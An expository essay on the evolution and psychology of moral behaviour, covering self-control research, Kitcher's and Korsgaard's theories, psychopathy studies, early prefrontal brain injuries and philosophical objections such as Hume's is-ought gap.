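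A habit avoids the comparison altogether, so a boy who takes off his hat at dinner without thinking has nothing to resist. Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues (2012) asked about 200 German adults, several times a day for a week, what they wanted at that moment. People who scored high on self-control reported fewer conflicts between their desires and their aims, and they resisted their desires less. Much of what looks like strong willpower may therefore come from arranging one's life so that willpower is needed less often.

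### Kitcher's commands

The man's rule protects his friend as well as his own plans. In *The Ethical Project* (2011), Philip Kitcher argues that ethics began with commands people gave themselves to make up for failures of altruism.

Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, defines altruism psychologically. An altruist adjusts its own wishes to fit those it sees in another animal, without expecting to gain by it. Chimpanzees and bonobos need some of this disposition to live in mixed groups. But it fails when the reward is tempting enough or the other animal belongs to a rival alliance. A fight may follow, and the apes then have to repair the damage. Smith's *Function and Truth in Ethics* quotes a passage from *The Ethical Project* in which Kitcher says that chimpanzees in a very tense group can spend up to six hours a day huddled together.

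Our ancestors found it easier to prevent trouble than to deal with it afterwards. Kitcher calls the ability to do this normative guidance. In its earliest form, someone recognised an act as the sort that causes trouble and told themselves, "Don't do that!" Fear of how others in the group would react motivated them to obey. Groups later drew on other emotions, including pride in belonging and awe of ancestors and gods who could see what other people couldn't. Kitcher thinks the first rules told people to share and not to be violent, and that people worked these rules out together in small bands at least 50,000 years ago.

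These emotions could help with the problem of delay because a person feels them at once. If taking the cash brings an immediate pang worth −1, the temptation is worth 3 instead of 4, which is less than the friendship's 3.3. The economist Robert Frank made a similar point about guilt in 1988. Because its effect is immediate, a conscience might also restrain people better than the distant prospect of a punishment, even a severe one.

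Where Kitcher lacks evidence that all this happened, he offers what he calls a "how possibly" explanation, meant only to show that people could have arrived at ethics without divine revelation or special insight into moral truth. Braddock and Rosenberg (2012) offer a rival history, in which ethics began much earlier than Kitcher's date, as a set of solutions to other problems of survival. Kitcher (2012) answers in *Afterthoughts* that 50,000 years was only a minimum and that failures of altruism were part of all those other problems, since early humans could solve them only by working together. That is plausible, but it defines altruism failure so broadly that almost any breakdown of cooperation would count as one.

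Critics also asked how people without rules could agree on some. Kitcher concedes that his account of this stage is probably too simple. He thinks limited altruism was enough for these people to talk over past quarrels, and that rules and sympathy then strengthened each other. A few successful rules allowed more cooperation, which made people care more about one another.

Macaques and chimpanzees can restrain their impulses, which makes it hard to defend Kitcher's earlier description of chimpanzees as "wantons", creatures at the mercy of whichever impulse strikes them. De Waal (2014), in *Natural normativity*, describes an experiment in which low-ranking male macaques kept away from females while the dominant male watched from inside a transparent box, but mated freely once the experimenters took him away. Chimpanzees can wait up to 18 minutes for a larger reward, and like children they play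 with toys more while they wait, apparently to distract themselves.

So apes can check an impulse when acting on it would leave them worse off. Kitcher's theory can still be right if rule-following was new in humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* defines normative guidance as being motivated through judgements about how people ought to act, and none of these experiments shows that apes are motivated in this way. But Kitcher's first stage does not require such judgements, because a macaque that fears the dominant male could obey something very like "Don't do that!"

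### What the prefrontal cortex contributes

Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel (2009) studied self-control in 37 people who said they were dieting. The dieters rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for healthiness. Then, in a brain scanner, they chose between each food and one they had rated as neutral on both. Nineteen mostly turned down tasty but unhealthy food, and the other 18 mostly didn't.

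In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low down behind the forehead, rose with how much a person wanted the food. In the dieters with little self-control, this activity followed taste alone, whereas in the others it also reflected health. When people resisted a tempting food, the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and further to the side, was more active, and its activity was linked to that of the ventromedial region. The researchers concluded that self-control works by lowering the value a person places on the tempting thing. However, the scans show only which activity goes with which choice, and breaking a diet does not wrong anyone, so the finding may not extend to moral norms.

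Researchers have to interfere with the prefrontal cortex to find out whether it causes people to act on a norm. Daria Knoch and colleagues (2006) did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, in this case 20 Swiss francs, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Neither gets anything if the offer is rejected, so players who turn down a low offer punish unfairness at their own expense. Before the game, the researchers used magnetic pulses to reduce activity in the right or left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of the men who would receive the offers, or gave them a sham treatment.

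Men with a suppressed right side accepted offers of only 4 francs about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 15 per cent for those with a suppressed left side and 9 per cent after the sham. All three groups judged such offers equally unfair, so the pulses seem to have weakened the men's ability to act on the norm while leaving their knowledge of it intact.

That reading assumes the money was the temptation and rejecting it took restraint. But anger at an unfair offer is also an impulse. Molly Crockett and colleagues found in 2008 that people with temporarily lowered serotonin, a change often associated with impulsiveness, rejected more unfair offers, again without judging them any less fair. If rejection comes from anger, Knoch's pulses may have made it easier for the men to take the money calmly.

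Christian Ruff, Giuseppe Ugazio and Ernst Fehr (2013) tested how people obey a norm rather than how they enforce it. Each of their 63 participants received money and decided how much to pass to an anonymous partner, knowing that people generally consider an equal split fair. In some rounds, the partner could punish a stingy player. A weak electric current that made the right lateral prefrontal cortex more excitable led people to give more under threat of punishment, but less when there was no threat. A current that made the region less excitable had the opposite effects. Neither current changed what people thought was fair or how much punishment they expected.

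If the region simply restrained selfishness, giving would have changed in the same direction with and without the threat. The region may do something more general, such as adjusting behaviour to what is advisable in the situation. In that case, it would support the kind of situational compliance Kochanska saw in toddlers at least as much as it supports conscience.

Two further studies complicate these findings. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of the Right Lateral Prefrontal Cortex*, report that stimulation did change people's beliefs about the norm in a game where players pay into a common pot. Li and colleagues (2019) acknowledge in *Corrigendum* that two related papers used data from the same 83 students, so the three papers do not independently confirm one another. Gross, Emmerling and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulation of Pro-Sociality and Rule-Following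 with Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, point out that the fair act in most such games is also the generous one, so these games cannot show whether stimulation alters respect for rules or concern for others. In the task they designed, an explicit rule could require payments that were good or bad for either person. If a brain region supports rule-following, stimulating it should affect whether people obey the rule even when obeying is unkind.

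### Children who can wait

Finding out whether self-control keeps people out of trouble over a lifetime requires following them for years rather than testing them for a few minutes in a laboratory. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues (2011) followed 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers, observers and, later, the children themselves reported on the children's self-control between the ages of 3 and 11. Of the fifth with the least self-control, 43 per cent had a criminal conviction by the age of 32, compared with 13 per cent of the fifth with the most. The association remained after the researchers accounted for intelligence and family social class.

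Self-control also predicted differences within families. Among about 500 pairs of British fraternal twins, the twin with poorer self-control at five was more likely to be behaving antisocially at 12. Their shared home can't explain this difference, though differences in their genes might. A more serious problem is that the Dunedin measure of self-control included impulsive aggression, so to some extent the study found that aggressive children were more likely to break the law as adults.

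The marshmallow test is used to measure self-control in children. A child can eat one treat now or wait for the experimenter to come back and get two. In the original studies, children at a Stanford University nursery who waited longer had better exam results as teenagers. Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan (2018) repeated the analysis with 918 children from much more varied backgrounds, concentrating on 552 whose mothers had no university degree. The correlation between waiting at age four and school achievement at 15 was about half as large as in the original studies, and it shrank by a further two thirds once they allowed for family background, early ability and home environment. They found hardly any association between waiting and bad behaviour at 15, the outcome more relevant to moral behaviour.

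Waiting may also depend on trust. In 2013 Celeste Kidd and colleagues had an adult promise 28 children better art supplies before the marshmallow test. Children who got the supplies then waited 12 minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and those who didn't waited three minutes. A child from a home where promised treats seldom appear may be right to eat the first one. The Dunedin ratings probably predict more than the marshmallow test because they draw on years of behaviour in many settings rather than one decision about one adult.

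Psychologists also used to think that self-control runs down with use, a theory known as ego depletion. In a 1998 experiment, Roy Baumeister and colleagues found that people who had eaten radishes while resisting chocolate biscuits gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. The theory implied that honest people would cheat more at the end of a tiring day. But a 2016 test in 23 laboratories, with 2,141 participants, found an effect close to zero. A larger test in 36 laboratories, by Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021), also found no reliable effect. People may still behave worse when they are exhausted, but the standard experiments give little reason to believe that one act of restraint leaves less willpower for the next.

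### Whether selfishness is the impulse

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak (2012) argued that people's first impulse is often to cooperate and that deliberation makes them more selfish. This reverses the assumption in the work above that selfishness is the impulse and following a norm takes effort. In their main experiments, four strangers each received 40 cents and could put any of it into a common pot, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. Each cent contributed returned only half a cent to the player who gave it, so players earned the most by keeping everything. People who decided quickly gave more than people who decided slowly. Those told to decide within ten seconds also gave more than those told to think for at least ten.

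Rand and his colleagues attributed this to learning. In daily life people mostly deal with others they will meet again, so cooperation usually pays off and becomes a habit. They bring the habit into the laboratory and notice only on reflection that these strangers can't reward or punish them. The explanation fits model-free learning well. It also fits the brain scans that FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner (2018) review in *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action*. In those scans, following norms of fairness and trust engaged regions that process reward, while breaking them engaged regions involved in conflict and control.

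In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated the time-pressure version of the experiment with about 3,600 people and failed to replicate the original result. People told to hurry gave almost exactly as much as those told to wait. A difference of about ten percentage points appeared only when the researchers excluded everyone who had missed the time limit. That comparison is unfair, because people who need longer to decide may be less generous to begin with. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues (2020) pooled the available studies and found that the remaining effect came mainly from experiments that told people to rely on their emotions. That instruction may simply hint that the experimenter wants them to be kind.

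Haste did not make people detectably more generous or greedier in the tests, so the results are not evidence that selfishness is the natural impulse. The toddlers who fetched a stranger's clothes peg within ten seconds didn't seem to be struggling with themselves. Whether a person needs self-control to follow a norm probably depends on what is at stake and how thoroughly they have learned the norm.

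### Governing oneself by reasons

Self-control serves bad aims as readily as good ones. A patient burglar needs a lot of it, and so do the macaques that wait for the dominant male to leave. It can even work against kindness. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery. When he doesn't, he is giving in to temptation by the standards he has learned, and he despises himself for being weak.

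Kitcher gives the example of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman felt uneasy but did as he was asked. He decided to oppose slavery only in the following months, as he thought it over and argued with other Quakers, and he campaigned against it for most of his adult life. More willpower would not have helped him on the day of the sale, because he needed to ask whether the standard he was following was a good one.

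Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, thinks evolutionary accounts of morality neglect this ability. She had already made this point in reply to de Waal's (2005) lecture against veneer theory. In *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, Korsgaard (2010) calls it normative self-government, the capacity to be moved to do something by the thought that you ought to do it. She believes that other animals lack it. Accounts of helping, sharing and sympathy describe what moral motives aim at, but she thinks morality also lies in the form the motive takes.

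The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) mentions a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys went without food after learning that getting it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, or they may have been unable to bear its reaction. Either way, one motive could have outweighed another. By contrast, Kant describes a man who needs a loan and wants to promise to repay it, though he knows he can't. He stops to ask whether it is permissible to get out of trouble this way, so he has noticed what is moving him and is asking whether it is a good reason.

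In *Treating people as ends in themselves*, Korsgaard told Marshall that the usual picture of reason and passion fighting for control makes little sense. If reason were just another force in the fight, it would be no different from a second passion, and it would be hard to explain why the result was the person's own act. In the picture she prefers, passions make proposals and reason decides. On that view, a discounting formula that compares 4 with 3.3 would describe two proposals that the man with the cash has yet to decide between.

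The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case of precommitment in which a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will one day inherit large estates. He expects to grow conservative, so he signs a contract now to give the land away. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse even if his older self begs. Unlike Odysseus, who expects to be irrational when he hears the Sirens, the nobleman expects only that his values will be different. Korsgaard objects that he is binding his later self without having given any reason to dismiss that self's values. She argues that he should either regard his later values as irrational or take them into account now, since a preference doesn't deserve protection just because it came first.

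Korsgaard guesses that our ancestors might have become rational and self-governing by learning to dominate their own instincts, much as a dominant animal controls a subordinate. Low-ranking animals hold back in front of dominant ones, sometimes without any threat, and she thinks this looks like respect for authority. Mihailov (2015), in *Does the Origin of Normativity Stem from the Internalization of Dominance Hierarchies?*, doubts that rank involves anything like authority. Young monkeys ignore rank until their elders punish them. One female baboon groomed a low-ranking male with her body hidden behind a boulder, so that the dominant male could see only her head. Her behaviour evidently had more to do with avoiding trouble than with respecting authority.

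De Waal answers the general objection by saying that animals follow standards too. A spider mends a damaged web until it matches a template, and about thirty species of primate make up after fights. In one case, a male chimpanzee held out his hand to his opponent ten minutes after chasing him up a tree, and they were soon kissing and grooming. De Waal argues that they are restoring a relationship to the state it should be in. But he says it is unclear whether animals feel any obligation, and he can't answer Korsgaard with a definition that covers spiders, because she is asking about that feeling and the thought behind it.

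His most suggestive evidence concerns the macaques that mated while the dominant male was away. When the dominant male returned, they greeted him with exaggerated submission, and the experimenters wondered whether they knew they had broken a rule. Mihailov replies that submitting in advance is also a good way to lessen the punishment. De Waal is also cautious, because studies of dogs have found that their guilty look depends on how the owner behaves and is poor evidence of whether they feel bound by a rule. These findings count against Churchland's view that a skulking dog feels a kind of guilt.

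Kitcher accepts part of Korsgaard's point. He distinguishes what he calls "nice behavior" from conduct that people reflect on and judge by rules, and says he set out to explain the second. But he denies that there is any special ethical point of view. On his account, a conscience is a mixture of fear, pride, sympathy and solidarity, and the mixture is an advantage because when one motive fails, another can take its place. Korsgaard would find this account incomplete. She says that if you feed a starving man only because you like being nice, you haven't recognised that he has any claim on you. Kitcher could answer that the man is more likely to be fed if the people around him have several reasons to feed him.

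Churchland treats a moral rule as one constraint among many in a decision, which leaves no room for a separate judge. De Waal quotes her as writing in *Braintrust* that basic emotions orient us "to do what we prudently ought". A Kantian would object to "prudently", since it might be prudent for the man to keep the cash if his friend will never find out. Churchland can reply that affection and the fear of disgrace also motivate him against keeping it, but that still describes a contest of desires, which is what Korsgaard objects to.

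When Marshall asked Korsgaard whether naturalists such as Churchland worried her, she said that their arguments didn't worry her much. She argued that scientists who doubt that reason guides action still ask what they have good reason to believe. Someone deciding what to do has to ask a similar question, and a theory of how brains decide won't answer it for them. She is right, but this doesn't show that the brain reaches an answer by a process different in kind from weighing. Suppose the man returns his friend's money when the sum is small and spends it when the sum is large. Churchland would say that the larger temptation outweighed the rule, and Korsgaard would say that passion had taken the place of reason. Both would predict the same behaviour, so observing it can't show which of them is right.

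## What psychopathy and early brain injury show

If moral behaviour depends on caring about others, learning from punishment and controlling impulses, people who lack one of these should misbehave in a recognisable way. A child who didn't care about others would snatch toys whenever the adults left the room. A child who couldn't learn from punishment would keep snatching them in front of adults, even after being punished. A child with little self-control would know the rule, break it, feel sorry and break it again. Researchers can't remove these capacities to test this, so they have studied people who already seem to lack them, mostly people with psychopathy and people with injuries to the prefrontal cortex.

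### Who counts as a psychopath

Psychopathy is a combination of deceitfulness, callousness, recklessness and repeated, varied crime. The Marshall Project (2025) traces the idea's popularity to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley's book *The Mask of Sanity* (1941) and to a checklist that the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. According to Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?*, an assessor using the current version of the checklist scores a person 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items and usually sets the cutoff for psychopathy at 25 or 30. Assessors base the scores on an interview and the person's records. Most of the people they assess are in prisons or secure hospitals.

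Two people with the same score can be very different. Four of the items concern emotional coldness, such as lack of remorse and lack of empathy. Someone who scored zero on all four could in principle still get 32 points from the rest. Other items record past offences, so high scorers will often have behaved badly.

Churchland told Undark that about 1 per cent of people are psychopaths, and that they lack guilt, shame and remorse and cannot form strong attachments. If so, they would be an ideal test of her theory, under which people without attachments should also lack a conscience. But the psychopathy checklist has no item on attachment to parents or friends, so studies that use it can't show whether a lack of attachment and a lack of conscience occur together.

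### Blair's theory of distress

James Blair proposed that people learn to avoid causing distress because they find others' distress unpleasant. He started from the observation that some animals stop attacking when their opponent shows submission. He argued that distress doesn't act as a punishment for psychopaths, so they never learn to avoid causing it. In the earlier example, the crying (−0.6) outweighed the toy (0.5). If the crying counts for only −0.1, taking the toy is worth 0.4 whenever no adult is looking.

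Blair and colleagues tested the first step in 1997 by showing pictures to 18 psychopathic prisoners and 18 others while measuring how much they sweated. The psychopaths sweated less than the others at pictures of people in distress, but about as much at threatening pictures. The theory predicts this pattern, but the groups were small.

Later studies of empathy give it much less support. Palo Alto University summarises a review by Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen and colleagues (2025) of 66 studies that used Hare's checklist. Of 1,672 results, 89 per cent showed no significant link between psychopathy and empathy. The other 11 per cent is more than the 5 per cent or so expected by chance, so it could reflect a weak link. But larger studies found a link less often, and they should detect a real one more often.

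The studies in that review mostly asked people about their own empathy or had them name the emotion in a face. A person can recognise fear and be unmoved by it, so the review is stronger evidence against the common belief that psychopaths can't read other people's feelings than against Blair's account.

### Learning what to avoid

Passive avoidance learning is learning to hold back from an act that brings punishment. In 1957 David Lykken had people learn a sequence of lever presses by trial and error. At each step, one of the three wrong levers gave an electric shock. Psychopathic inmates learned the sequence as well as other people but were worse at avoiding the levers that gave shocks.

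Frank Schmauk varied the punishment in a similar task in 1970. Psychopathic prisoners were poor at avoiding shocks and the experimenter's disapproval, but they avoided losing money as well as anyone else, so they could evidently learn from a punishment they minded. This fits Churchland's claim that people learn from disapproval only if they care about it, although indifference to shocks has nothing to do with caring about others.

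Joseph Newman and David Kosson found in 1986 that the presence of a reward also matters. Prisoners learned by trial and error which numbers to respond to. When they could win money for right responses and lose it for wrong ones, psychopaths responded to the wrong numbers more often than other prisoners did. When they could only lose money, psychopaths did as well as the others. Newman's explanation is that psychopaths fail to notice signs of punishment while pursuing a reward. A child reaching for a toy is also pursuing a reward. A 1998 replication found the difference only among white prisoners with low anxiety, so it may not hold for psychopaths in general.

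These experiments suggest that some psychopaths learn less from certain punishments. But none of them used another person's suffering as the punishment, so they can't show whether Blair is right about distress.

### Moral rules and mere conventions

Children as young as three think that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with the teacher's permission. Psychologists call the rule against talking conventional and the rule against hitting moral. According to Blair's theory, children learn the difference because hitting makes someone cry. A psychopath should therefore think of hitting the way they think of talking in class, as wrong only because somebody forbids it.

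Blair tested this in 1995 with ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* notes that the patients were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder, a broader category than a high score on Hare's checklist. The psychopaths did not separate the two kinds of rule, but their error was the opposite of the one predicted. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that they tended to call every act wrong, no matter who permitted it. Blair suggested that they wanted to seem reformed. If he was right, we can learn little from their answers about what they believed.

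In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues used a version of the test in which calling everything wrong would not help. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were moral wrongs and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but intelligence and some components of the psychopathy score did. The result therefore doesn't rule out a problem in some psychopaths, but it removes the main evidence that psychopaths in general can't tell the two kinds of rule apart.

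Other tests of moral judgement give similar results. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants in total. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in dilemmas such as the footbridge case, and at 0.10 with less mature reasons for moral decisions. These correlations correspond to about 3 per cent and 1 per cent of the variation between people. In the dilemmas, the unusual choice saves more lives, so a utilitarian would call it correct.

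Larsen, a philosopher, concludes from this analysis that psychopaths' moral judgement may not differ from other people's at all. That goes slightly too far, because both correlations were statistically significant, but he is right that they are far too small to support the idea that psychopaths have no grasp of morality. He reached a similar conclusion in a broader 2020 review with Jarkko Jalava and Stephanie Griffiths.

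One exception is research described by SPSP, a society of social psychologists, in which young offenders with high psychopathy scores had unusual moral views on harm, cheating, authority and loyalty. Adults show less of this, either because their reasoning matures or because they learn what to say. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* also reports a difference: people with more psychopathic traits were more lenient about frightening someone, but judged physical injury almost normally. This supports Blair more directly than the dilemma studies do, because his theory concerns distress and most dilemmas are about death. However, the participants came from the general public, and few of them can have been psychopaths in Hare's sense.

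Maaike Cima and colleagues concluded in 2010 that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Their experiment tested only whether psychopaths know the difference, by asking for judgements about moral dilemmas. They inferred the lack of caring from how psychopaths behave, but impulsiveness, drug use or a violent neighbourhood could also lead someone who knows the rules to break them.

### Scans that disagree

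Several theories trace psychopathy to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region whose activity tracked how much dieters wanted a food. In *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex*, Deming, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 scanning studies of this region and two of its neighbours. Of 1,573 statistical tests, 85 per cent found no link with psychopathy. Among studies of activity in the ventromedial region, 13 per cent found less activity in people with higher total psychopathy scores and 10 per cent found more. In the studies that found less, the differences were in scattered spots, often mostly outside the region.

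Six of the studies scanned people as they learned that a signal meant something unpleasant was coming. Thirteen of their 14 tests of the ventromedial region found no difference, but each study included only 15 to 50 people and could easily have missed a modest one.

Some reviewers see a much clearer pattern. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* links psychopathy to abnormalities in the brain's emotional systems. Reviewers may disagree because some pass over null results. Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, found that 64 per cent of the results in 38 studies of brain structure were null, compared with 9 per cent of those cited in 45 reviews. Even so, 36 per cent of the studies' results were positive, many more than chance would produce, although researchers may also have chosen analyses that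 gave positive results.

Churchland agrees that scans show no consistent differences. She told Undark that the trouble must therefore lie in individual neurons and their networks, which are too fine for a scanner to detect. She also said that "the wiring just isn't there" and that the structures involved are at the front of the brain. The scans don't support that much confidence, because we would also expect inconsistent results if the checklist groups together people who behave badly for different reasons.

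### Two injuries in infancy

People with brain injuries provide better evidence about causes, because doctors can see and date the damage. In 1999 Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal injuries as babies. One, a woman of 20, was run over by a vehicle at 15 months. The other, a man of 23, had surgery at three months to remove a tumour from his right frontal lobe.

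The woman seemed to recover within days, but by the age of three she hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and attacked people. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The man had only mild difficulties at first, but after leaving school he ran up debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt or much sign of empathy. Both had normal intelligence. They also had devoted middle-class parents and well-behaved siblings, so a bad home is an unlikely explanation.

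The researchers had the two patients play a card game. Two of the decks paid $100 a card but cost $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net loss of $250. The other two paid $50 a card and cost $250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy players came to prefer the decks with the smaller payouts, and they began to sweat slightly before choosing a risky card. The two patients kept choosing the losing decks and never sweated beforehand. A sudden loud noise made them sweat normally, so they could react to something unpleasant. In temporal-difference learning, that reaction should shift earlier, to the moment of choice, but theirs did not.

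Six people who had suffered prefrontal injuries as adults played just as badly. The two younger patients differed from them in moral knowledge. When Anderson and colleagues asked whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, the two reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as a ten-year-old might. They also thought of few ways to settle a quarrel. People injured as adults usually do well on such tests. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021) lists a man injured at 35 whose moral reasoning was at least as advanced as most adults'.

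Conduct differed too. Anderson's team had studied more than 25 people who had suffered brain injuries as adults. These people were often impulsive and made disastrous decisions, but they seldom stole or became violent, and most of the harm they did was to themselves.

### Does the age of injury matter?

In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues compared early and late injuries more systematically. According to Ulu (2014), in *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer*, they studied eight people with ventromedial injuries acquired at age 16 or earlier, nine with early injuries elsewhere in the brain, six with ventromedial injuries acquired in adulthood and 12 healthy people. The participants answered 50 questions of the form "Would you … in order to …?"

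People with early ventromedial injuries more often said yes to purely selfish acts, such as cheating on their taxes or harming an annoying boss. People injured as adults rejected these acts about as often as healthy people did. University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical for moral* (2014) reports that the early group answered normally when asked whether to lie to save others from harm. They therefore seem to value other people's welfare but give it too little weight against their own interests.

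The researchers think the ventromedial region is necessary for learning from other people's reactions to dislike selfish acts, but not for remembering the lesson later. The selfish answers were most common in people injured before the age of five, as this explanation predicts. But there were only eight patients, so one or two unusual people could have produced that pattern.

A patient who answers yes to "Would you?" may think the act is permissible, or may know it is wrong and admit to being willing to do it. Taber-Thomas and colleagues found similarly selfish answers when they reanalysed data from psychopathic prisoners, and those answers are ambiguous in the same way. People injured as adults were unusually willing to approve of smothering a crying baby to save a group, so later injuries can also alter moral judgement.

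Lloyd and colleagues reviewed 27 studies and concluded that earlier injuries generally do more damage to moral thinking, but the results depend heavily on the test. Two studies using the same kind of test also disagreed. The first found that 25 adolescents with head injuries were as morally mature as healthy ones, but the later one found that injured adolescents were less mature.

Early brain injuries often do less harm than late ones because a young brain can reorganise. Children who lose the whole left half of the cortex can still learn to talk. *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* suggests another reason why ventromedial damage might be an exception: other brain areas may need signals from this region to develop properly. An early injury could therefore disturb much more of the brain than a scan shows. In that case, the patients' ignorance of moral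 rules might not come from a failure to learn from punishment.

### Separating care, learning and restraint

The injury cases most strongly support Churchland's claim that children need to learn from consequences to acquire norms. Good parents and normal intelligence did not make up for the two early injuries. The adult cases show that people can still know norms after losing much of their ability to act sensibly on them, so self-control needs its own explanation.

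The evidence that moral behaviour depends on caring is weaker. The two patients injured in infancy had little empathy, but they also learned poorly from penalties and behaved impulsively, so we can't tell from their behaviour what a lack of caring does by itself. Even the card game is ambiguous, because a player who chooses a losing deck might not have learned that it loses, or might know but be unable to resist the $100. Psychopaths should be a better test of caring, but the checklist doesn't reliably identify people who lack it. Many prisoners also had violent or neglectful childhoods, and the Bucharest study suggests severe neglect can make some children callous.

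The injury studies avoid some of these problems, but their samples may be biased. Two of the earliest well-documented patients, described in 1990, came to psychiatrists because of their behaviour. A child with a similar injury who grew up kind and law-abiding would be much less likely to be included in such a study. Researchers could avoid this by following every child who has a prefrontal injury, whatever their later behaviour, and testing separately whether they learn from losing a reward and from seeing someone cry.

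## Whether an account of origins can say what is right

Steven Anderson's team could explain why the woman who was run over at 15 months grew up to steal from her family, but their explanation does not show what is wrong with stealing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two senses of the word "morality". In the empirical sense, morality is a set of facts about people, such as their feelings of guilt and their readiness to condemn cheats. In the normative sense, it is how people ought to live, even if nobody lives that way. Darwin and Churchland mainly set out to explain morality in the empirical sense. Philosophers have raised four main objections, some to the explanation and some to the conclusions its supporters draw about how to live.

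### Kindness without a sense of duty

Joyce (2006), in *Inhibitions vs. Prohibitions*, an extract from his book *The Evolution of Morality*, distinguishes not wanting to harm people from believing that one mustn't. His example is someone who loves her neighbours and never wants to hurt them, but has never thought that hurting them would be wrong.

Richard Joyce thinks that people treat moral judgements as having a special authority, which he calls "practical clout". Advice to take the early train no longer applies once you say you don't mind arriving late, but the rule against snatching still applies to a four-year-old who says "But I don't care about her".

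Christophe Al-Saleh makes a similar complaint in his review of *Braintrust*. If you see your neighbour beating his wife, you may pity her, you may feel an urge to call the police, and you may think that he is acting wrongly. Al-Saleh says that Churchland explains such feelings without ever showing convincingly what they have to do with the judgement. The objection runs:

1. Darwin and Churchland explain why people want to help others, dislike hurting them and care about approval.
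2. A person could have all these feelings without judging any act to be right or wrong.
3. A moral judgement claims authority over people whatever they want.
4. Therefore, explaining the feelings does not explain moral judgement.

Darwin and Churchland can reply that they also describe how people learn norms. Children grow up among adults who don't accept "I don't want to" as an excuse. A boy who has to take off his hat at dinner learns a rule that applies to him whether he likes it or not. If he later learns to give himself such orders, as Kitcher thinks our ancestors did, they will seem to have authority over his wishes.

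But this also makes the rule about hats seem inescapable, and that rule isn't a moral one. If his father allowed both, the boy would happily keep his hat on but would still think it wrong to hit someone. If Blair is right that children learn this difference from a victim's crying, enforcement would explain why people can't opt out of a rule, and concern for victims would explain why some rules seem to hold whatever the authorities say. Together, the two would explain more than kindness, but nobody has shown that they combine in this way.

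Joyce thinks that natural selection gave people a disposition to believe that they are required to help one another, and that this disposition develops in the right surroundings. Lecture notes from Harvard University (2022) explain why he rejects two alternatives. Our ancestors can't have helped one another in order to spread their genes, because they knew nothing about genes. Selection could have given them a desire to help, but distraction, exhaustion or a stronger desire can defeat it.

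Joyce borrows from Hume the idea that people project their feelings onto the world. Someone who is disgusted by a betrayal takes the wrongness to be a feature of the betrayal itself. According to *The Evolution of Morality*, Singer's (2006) review of Joyce's book, Joyce thinks selection favoured this illusion because people who feel guilty about letting a friend down make more reliable partners than people who only calculate.

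The kind of moral belief Joyce describes would help the man who is looking after his friend's cash. The value he places on keeping the friendship shrinks with delay, but his belief that he must return the money need not weaken. The belief still has to motivate him, though. People who injure the prefrontal cortex as adults often keep their moral knowledge but make disastrous decisions, so Joyce's account depends on emotions and self-control as much as Churchland's does.

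Peter Singer doubts that the line between feeling and judgement is as sharp as Joyce makes it. Joyce denies that chimpanzees make moral judgements, because they have no language in which to commit themselves to a standard. Singer cites a quarrel that de Waal observed. A chimpanzee called Puist had helped Luit to fend off Nikkie. When Nikkie later attacked Puist, she beckoned to Luit for help, but he did nothing, and afterwards she furiously attacked him. De Waal suggested that her sense of justice might be the same as ours. But Luit had let Puist herself down, and she could be angry about that without holding him to a standard. Her anger would be better evidence of moral judgement if he had deserted another chimpanzee.

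### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), Hume complained that writers on morals describe how things are and then start saying how they ought to be, without explaining the change. Applied to Churchland, his point gives this argument:

1. Churchland's theory consists of statements about what people feel, learn and do.
2. Nobody can deduce what people ought to do from such statements alone.
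3. Therefore, the theory does not establish what anyone ought to do.

For example, snatching makes other children cry, but to conclude from this that children ought not to snatch, we also need the premise that they ought not to make others cry without good reason. Logicians know of exceptions to Hume's rule, but they are useless. For instance, anything follows from a contradiction, including "You ought not to steal", but Singer calls this derivation a trick.

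Churchland accepts the argument but denies that it matters much. According to Margaret Boden's 2011 review of *Braintrust* in Times Higher Education, Churchland takes Hume to have meant only that nobody can strictly deduce an "ought" from an "is". Churchland thinks people hardly ever solve moral problems by deduction, because they weigh many constraints at once.

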